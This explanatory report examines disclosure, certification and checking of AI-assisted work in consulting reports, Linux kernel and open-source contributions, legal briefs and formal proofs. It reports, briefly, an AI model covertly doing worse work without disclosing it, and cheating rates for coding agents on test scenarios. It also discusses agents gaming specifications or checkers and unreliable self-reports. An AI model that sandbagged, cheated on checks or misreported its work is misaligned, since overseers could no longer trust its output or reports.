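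These officials would have learned little from a general notice that AI had helped prepare the report. A notice that AI had "completed" the citations might have worried them, but if Deloitte had written that AI formatted the citations, they could easily have thought it harmless. The computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey put formatting references among the tasks that least needed disclosure.

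After a journalist asked questions, the department checked each reference in the report and an accompanying statement, marking it as accurate or in need of review. It could not find many of the sources. The department was therefore able to do such a check, but its results were inconsistent even when it had reason to suspect errors. The report repeatedly cited a document from the government ombudsman as number 3 of 2017, when it was number 2. The checkers flagged this mistake in two footnotes and marked it as accurate in two others.

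Deloitte's second check was also incomplete. The firm said the September corrections came from a comprehensive independent review under its chief risk officer. But the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

Officials could have found the problem in July by checking a small sample of the report's 141 footnotes. If 20 of them cited something that did not exist, an official who looked up ten at random would have had about an 80% chance of finding at least one. This would have taken an hour or two and would not have depended on Deloitte's candour. A very specific notice might have prompted the same check, but routine sampling seems much more reliable.

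### New terms for suppliers

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published model contract clauses on AI on 17 March 2025, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*. Deloitte had started work by then but had not yet delivered. The clauses are optional. *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, by the law firm Mallesons, explains that they require a supplier to get written approval before using AI to provide a service, check that its outputs are "accurate and reliable", and keep records of which systems it used and how.

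The Department of Finance has since put similar terms into the standard forms for its consultancy panel, the list of approved firms through which the employment department hired Deloitte. Most central government bodies have to use the panel. According to a Department of Finance message to suppliers, a buyer can either refuse to allow AI or consent to its use. If the buyer consents, firms must explain in their quotes which systems they would use, how and to what extent. Firms that win the work may use only approved systems, must carry out "quality assurance checks" on the outputs and must keep detailed records.

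The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) warns buyers who might refuse consent that excluding AI "could increase the delivery time and project costs". If consultants had to quote for a job both with and without AI, buyers would at least see how much the AI saves and how much of that saving could pay for checking.

Requiring consent could still fail to prevent the problem in the Deloitte case if a buyer approves a system without limiting its tasks. The department had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing code, and Deloitte's staff then used ChatGPT and an in-house tool on the citations. Mallesons advises agencies to decide whether they are approving a system or each use of it, and warns that approving every use could delay a large project. A sensible compromise would be to approve routine uses together but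 require separate consent for any use involving evidence, quotations or sources.

These terms are closer to a certificate that the work was reviewed than to one that it is accurate. Mallesons doubts that suppliers can guarantee what an AI system produces, but thinks they can check the work they deliver. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that the government's AI plan for the public service also proposes a clause making consultants fully responsible for their services "regardless of whether generative AI is used". Under such a clause, a buyer could complain about an invented source without proving where it came from.

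Governments outside Australia also have reason to worry. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies under real researchers' names. In early 2026, the US General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, proposed a compulsory contract clause on AI. The clause would set requirements for disclosure, data rights, security and performance, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). It would cover AI that contractors use to do the work as well as AI that the government buys, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*.

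### A price, a refund and the working papers

A government client can hold back part of a consultant's fee until it is satisfied, whereas a journal has usually paid the author nothing it could take back. If checking a footnote takes ten minutes and a consultant's time costs $300 an hour, checking all 141 footnotes in the Deloitte report would have cost about $7,000. The final instalment was $97,587, so the check would have paid for itself if there was more than about a 7% chance that errors would cost Deloitte that money, even ignoring the damage to its reputation.

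However, the size of the refund was partly accidental, because it matched the last instalment rather than the harm done or the cost of putting things right. The Department of Finance's guide recommends linking payments to milestones, so a buyer could make the last payment larger and release it only after checking a sample of the sources. The contract could also set a fixed deduction for each nonexistent source, similar to the Oregon court's fines for lawyers.

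Contracts can also give the client access to material that opponents in court and journal readers rarely see. Deloitte's staff gave the AI a complete list of their sources. If the department had obtained that list, it could have checked the footnotes for works that weren't on it. The model clauses entitle agencies to ask for records of AI use, but Mallesons points out that this right lasts only while the supplier is using AI to deliver the service. Questions about Deloitte's report began seven weeks after delivery, so the right to inspect needs to continue well beyond the final payment.

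Standard Australian government contracts also require suppliers to report "significant events", including matters that could damage the government's reputation. Eleven days after the first newspaper story, Deloitte made its admission about the citations in a letter to help the Department of Finance decide whether the errors counted as a significant event.

All these rights belong to the client, which may not want to discover that the report it commissioned is unreliable. Rudge had no contract with Deloitte and no right to its working papers, and could spot the errors only because the department had published the report. When a government keeps a consultant's report confidential, outside experts can't check it, so the government's own officials need to look up the sources before they pay.

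## Work produced by AI agents

Deloitte's staff used AI for a few limited tasks, but in software development, AI agents often do most of the work. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A coding agent can read a project's files, write a change, run the tests and submit the result. Much of this work happens in open-source projects, which publish their code and a record of every change, so researchers can see which changes carry an AI label and how people responded to them.

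Developers save their work in commits, each a set of changes with a short message. To offer changes to someone else's project, they usually open a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and then either merge or close.

### The Linux kernel's tag and signature

At a meeting in late 2025, maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, agreed that a person must be responsible for every patch (a proposed change) and that contributors should disclose the tools they use, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The developer Sasha Levin promised to write the policy down but did not commit to enforcing it.

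According to *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, a patch made with AI help should include the line "Assisted-by: LLM". It also needs a "Signed-off-by" line, which only a person may add.

The first line is plainly a disclosure, but the second is harder to classify because it certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works or whether anybody has read it. The kernel's documentation separately requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". A developer who signs off AI-generated code she hasn't read has therefore broken the kernel's policy without necessarily signing a false statement.

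The policy also requires an agent that finds a nontrivial bug to try to write a reproducer, a short program that triggers the fault. The agent must then write a fix, test it and state what it could not test. It must never send anything itself. The reproducer is much more useful than the tag because a maintainer can run it and see the bug.

Until July 2026, the tag also named the AI tool and the model version. Christian Brauner (2026), a kernel developer, removed both in a patch titled *Simplify attribution*. He argued that the names provided "free advertising to proprietary software companies while adding little or no useful information". Mark Brown (2026) recalled that the names were there to help developers assess patches. Brauner replied that this was "just useless for us".

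### Bans, disclosure and instructions to agents

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 software project policies on AI use, mostly from the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds call for a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code. Nearly half (48.8%) require disclosure, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable.

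The programming language Zig and the video downloader yt-dlp ban AI from every kind of contribution. Deno, a system for running JavaScript, requires only disclosure. Contributors must mention AI in the pull request and face "no penalty" for using it, but maintainers will reject the pull request if they suspect undisclosed use. Requests, a widely used Python library, also allows AI, but contributors must remove any credit to a language model as co-author and "take full ownership of every line". Like Florida's Supreme Court, Requests no longer asks about the tool and holds the person who submits the work responsible for it.

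Maintainers who ban AI have to judge contributions by how they look. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said that AI had only autocompleted code. The evidence doesn't settle who was right. The size of the pull request was a better reason to refuse it, since a volunteer can't be expected to review 8,770 lines from a stranger, whether or not AI wrote them.

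Deno's threat to reject work on suspicion risks penalising honest contributors. Horikawa and colleagues removed the AI labels from commits and trained software to recognise which ones agents had made. In a realistic mix, with about 6% of commits from agents, only 33% of the commits flagged by the best detector had originally carried an agent's label. A maintainer who rejected every flagged commit would therefore reject about two apparently human commits for each one labelled as an agent's. Some of those two may also be agents' work, because the researchers had to treat all unlabelled commits as human. The detectors relied mainly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change, which a contributor can easily alter.

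Some projects give instructions directly to AI agents. In its policy, llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tells fully autonomous agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. Terraform, a tool for managing computer infrastructure, asks agents to identify themselves in the pull request title "for expedited processing", according to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026). This could equally mean faster review or faster rejection.

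Projects can also remove the reward for careless work. In January 2026, the developers of the data-transfer tool curl stopped paying people who reported security flaws, after the share of valid reports fell from above 15% to below 5%, according to *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026). The maintainer blamed both AI-generated reports and worse human ones. Ending the payments discourages both without anyone having to tell them apart.

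### Who writes the label

Few contributors to the kernel use its tag. In the July discussion, another developer counted 706 tagged commits in an early version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. The developer complained that many people were ignoring the rule and thought the project should enforce it or drop it.

Li and colleagues found even lower disclosure rates in quantum computing. From January to September 2026, the median quantum project had AI disclosures in 0.43% of its pull requests, compared with 4.56% in mainstream projects. Yet 715 of the 917 people who answered a survey question (78%) said they used AI for quantum tasks. Many of those tasks may never have led to a pull request, but the gap is very large. A single contributor can also distort the figures. In one mainstream project, one person made 97% of the commits that disclosed AI use.

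How often developers disclose AI assistance varies widely with the AI tool. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, searched commit messages for the names of AI tools and analysed 14,300 commits. Developers explicitly credited AI in 80.5% of the commits that mentioned Claude but only 9.0% of those that mentioned GitHub's Copilot. These rates exclude commits where developers used AI without mentioning it, since the search could not find them.

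The difference probably arises because some tools add the label themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a label that users can change. Cursor, another coding tool, lets users turn its label off. The editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories (project archives) as they stood in December 2024. They found Cursor's settings files in 28,909 projects but no commits with its label. They found 385,668 commits labelled by Replit, which adds its label automatically.

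A default setting evidently produces far more labels than a rule that lets the author decide. It also means authors don't have to choose between being honest and being well regarded. But an automatic label can't remind anyone of their responsibilities, because nobody had to stop and write it.

Some open-source projects don't want AI contributions labelled. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the files in which projects give instructions to agents. Among projects with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting AI and 3.5% required it. In their rules on pull requests, 27.2% of projects required a test plan or other evidence that the change worked, while only about 6% required disclosure. These projects seem to have concluded, sensibly, that maintainers need to know whether the code works more than they need to know who wrote it.

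### Whether labelled work gets more review

Kraishan found that commits explicitly crediting AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments. This suggests slightly more scrutiny, though the choice of tool predicted how people responded far better than the wording of the credit did.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by agents with those by people in the same projects. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

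| | Pull requests by AI agents | Pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| Number studied | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Received any review | 71% | 65% |
| At least one person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Human review comments per 100 pull requests | 43 | 74 |

AI tools did all the reviewing for 58% of the agents' pull requests that received a review, so the closer scrutiny that agents' work appears to get is not all human. People took part in reviews about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the code, but they made far fewer review comments on agents' work. About a quarter of those comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix something. The comments counted as human review also include remarks like "thanks", so the table probably exaggerates how much checking took place.

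Maintainers also accept agents' work less often. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's, and that review times were similar. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at pull requests meant to make software faster. Somebody other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Maintainers merged about 95% of the approved pull requests in both groups.

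These comparisons can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of code quality, since agents may have submitted worse code. In the Microsoft experiment by Butler and colleagues, where the code was identical, disclosure made no difference. Maintainers' reasons for rejecting pull requests are also often unknown. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding that most rejected pull requests from agents were closed without any comment on the code.

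### When an agent does every step

Suppose a lawyer gives an agent her case file and asks for a brief. The agent runs 200 searches, opens 90 decisions and cites 20. She can look up those 20 and truthfully sign a certificate like Florida's. But she doesn't know what was in the other 70, or whether the agent read a decision in full or only a summary. If it misread a search result and dropped the leading case against her client, the brief may be badly wrong even though every citation is correct.

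The more detailed disclosure rules depend on the lawyer knowing how the work was done. Judge Vaden's order requires lawyers to mark the passages that AI drafted, which means every passage if an agent wrote the whole filing. Orders that require the tool's name are written for a single tool, but an agent may pass parts of the job to other models. The lawyer could disclose this accurately only if the software kept a record.

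A bare notice also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). A reviewer who checks only contributions with an AI notice can skip 90% of all contributions if a tenth carry the notice, but only 10% if nine-tenths do. Labeling the work done by hand would then be more efficient.

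The volume of work is probably a bigger problem than the wording of notices. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and a colleague spent half an hour reviewing them, or 18 seconds per line. If output rises 45-fold and review time stays the same, the colleague has 0.4 seconds per line. Even eight hours of review a day would allow only 6.4 seconds per line.

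Not all of that code needs equal care, and AI reviewers can check some of it. But AI review also creates work for people. In August 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, described unusually large late updates as the new normal, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026). Many of the fixes in those updates came from AI tools that had reviewed existing code.

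Reviewers who see mostly good output also tend to become less alert, as the doctors reading AI-drafted messages may have done. An agent's own account of its work cannot replace an alert reviewer, since OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work without disclosing it.

### Whether to name the tool

Naming the tool could become more useful as agents do more of the work, because some are much less trustworthy than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes cheating rates for agents across 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

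Suppose a client receives 100 pieces of work, half produced with GPT-6.2 Astra and half with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and has time to examine ten. If Gray Swan's rates applied, ten chosen at random would include about three in which the agent had cheated, while ten chosen from Gemini 3.8 Flash's work would include about six. So Brown had a good case for keeping model names in the kernel's tag.

However, the disclosure has to name the exact model, because "Gemini" alone would cover two Google models with rates of 8.0% and 62.8%. Among the policies that Hora and colleagues studied, 40 required the agent's name but only nine required the model version. The rates also come from safety tests and may not match how the models behave in ordinary work. An author who used a model with a bad reputation has a reason to name one with a better reputation instead.

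Knowing the model's name would be most useful to a client before the work begins. A client who learns afterwards that a consultant used an unreliable model can only check the report more carefully. Under the Australian consultancy panel's terms, which require consent in advance, the client could refuse to allow that model.

### Provenance records

A provenance record logs, during the work, which person or system produced each part. Horikawa and colleagues want coding agents to record authorship with every commit, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026), responding to the kernel's shorter tag, suggested listing the jobs AI had done, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". He found it easy to teach an agent to add this. A maintainer who sees that AI wrote both the code and its tests knows that the tests may share the code's mistakes.

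Other projects ask for more. Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, asks contributors to include their prompts or session logs if possible. SHAP, a library for explaining the output of statistical models, instructs Claude to track its own contributions and to distinguish between work it did independently, work it did under direction and work on which it only advised.

A log that the agent writes about itself is only as reliable as the agent, so it would be better for the surrounding software to record every file the agent opened and every command it ran. From that log, the lawyer could see that the agent never opened four of the 20 cases it cited, and read those four first. She could also list the decisions it opened but did not cite.

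The log would not show that the agent had understood what it opened. It could also run to thousands of entries, so in practice software would have to compare it with the finished brief. Lawyers would reasonably object to giving opponents a record of their research. A court could let them keep the log private but order them to disclose particular entries if a citation turned out to be false, much as it could with recordings of witness interviews.

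### Sampled audits

Random checks remain practical as volume grows, because the sample size needed hardly depends on the total amount of work. If 2% of changes contain a serious fault, an auditor who examines 50 at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one faulty change, whether the agents produced 1,000 changes or 45,000.

But finding a fault in the sample doesn't fix the faults outside it, so the client has to act on the result, for example by sending back the whole batch or checking much more of the next one. Sampling is also bad at finding rare but serious faults. If one change in 10,000 would expose customers' passwords, a sample of 50 has a 0.5% chance of including it. A company would do better to have people read every change to sensitive parts, such as login and payment, and sample the rest.

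### A person who answers for the work

Agents have no money or professional licence to lose, so accountability still requires a person. The signature on a Linux kernel contribution identifies that person, but the penalty in open source is usually no worse than a ban, because many contributors are volunteers whom the maintainers have never met. A lawyer or an engineer with an employer has much more to lose than these volunteers do. The maintainers of the terminal program Ghostty go further than a ban by keeping a public list of people who have submitted bad AI work, which other projects can use.

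Naming a responsible person is not enough if that person signs for far more work than anyone can read. They would be fully accountable for code that nobody had checked, just as LoDuca was for the brief in *Mata*. Projects can prevent this by limiting how much each person may submit. Kilo Code, a coding assistant, generally allows a contributor three open pull requests at a time. Unlike arXiv's monthly cap, this limits the work waiting for review rather than total output, so contributors whose work gets through review quickly can keep submitting more.

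Many projects also expect contributors to understand what they submit, which resembles Mirończuk's idea of authorial warrant. The software company PostHog tells contributors to "be ready to explain" their code. Maintainers can test this by asking questions, but the contributor may have an agent write the answers. That may be one reason 27.8% of the policies ban AI from comments and discussion, almost twice the share that ban it from code.

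### What a machine can check

In some fields, software can check a result, so readers don't have to trust anyone who worked on it. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps.

Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the checked version in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

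No person could honestly certify that they had reviewed work at that speed, but the proof-checking program rejects an invalid step whether a careful mathematician or a cheating agent wrote it. Machine checking therefore makes both disclosure and certification unnecessary for the steps of the proof, as long as the agents can't tamper with the checker.

People still have to decide whether the computer has checked the right theorem. If an agent defined "simple group" too narrowly, the program could accept a flawless proof of an easier theorem. Someone must compare the formal statement and its definitions with what mathematicians mean, and make sure that the proof doesn't rest on extra assumptions. This takes far less reading than going through the proof itself. The check also suits a certificate, because a mathematician can attest that they read each definition and compared it with a standard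 textbook.

The same gap exists in software. Suppose a company asks an agent for a program that sorts customers' names. If the only formal requirement is that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that deletes every name meets it, because an empty list counts as sorted. There should also have been a requirement that the output contain the same names as the input.

Most software has tests instead of formal proofs, and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of and had the resources to run. Li and colleagues found that 98.9% of the test circuits in three quantum computing frameworks used 20 qubits (units of quantum information) or fewer. Ordinary computers can't exactly simulate most circuits beyond a few tens of qubits, so nobody can directly compare their results with the right answer. The same paper describes a benchmarking program that reported inflated scores because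 an outdated component had dropped some instructions without warning.

| Work | What software can check | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step follows from the definitions and axioms | Whether the statement and definitions mean what mathematicians intended |
| Computer code | It passes the tests or meets a formal requirement | Whether the tests and requirements cover what users need |
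| Legal brief | The cited cases exist and the quotations match | Whether the argument is sound and what it leaves out |
| Consultant's report | The sources exist and the calculations give the stated results | Whether the method suits the question and the advice is sensible |

Machine checking is most complete for proofs and covers much less of a brief or a report. It still saves people from looking up citations, so they can spend that time on questions software can't settle. That benefit will disappear if an employer uses the saved time to produce more reports.

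### Judge Rosenstengel's order

Courtroom argument leaves almost no time for any of these checks. On 12 November 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel heard a workplace disability case against U.S. Steel in the Southern District of Illinois. Whenever she asked the plaintiff's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, a question, he typed on his phone and read out the answer, largely without looking up. He first said he was "just writing notes" into a system that pulled up the record (Wilkins, 2026, *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*). When asked directly, he admitted he was using AI. The judge told him to argue the case himself, but he carried on.

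The judge learned from Applewhite's admission that AI was involved, but neither she nor his opponent could check an answer before he gave the next one. Applewhite could hardly have checked them either. Some of the pauses lasted 20 to 30 seconds, according to Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026), and the judge saw no sign that he had considered whether the answers were accurate. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that he told Reuters he had used AI responsibly.

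Rosenstengel imposed no sanction. In her order of 30 November, she barred lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial". They may still use it to prepare documents, for which they remain responsible. Many open-source projects similarly accept AI-assisted code but want people to speak for themselves.

The rule may be too broad. Rosenstengel distinguished Applewhite's conduct from using AI "merely to expedite his search through the record", but her wording seems to prohibit that too. A lawyer who used AI to find the right page of a transcript, and then read the page, would be helping the court. But a complete ban is easy to enforce, because the judge can see a lawyer typing without having to ask why.

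Rosenstengel also addressed a footnote to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order". She asked any agent that can tell its user wants legal analysis during a hearing or trial to warn the user that courts generally frown on this. She also asked it to advise the user to consult the local rules, the rules of professional conduct and the judge. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who wrote about the footnote for Reason, thought it was unclear whether such a note would affect any AI program.

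A warning to AI agents can affect only those that read it. A coding agent is likely to find a project's instructions because they are among the files it works on. An agent helping a lawyer in another courtroom has no reason to open an order about U.S. Steel, where the warning is in a footnote on the last page. Companies that sell AI tools to lawyers could put the same warning in the instructions that their agents always receive.
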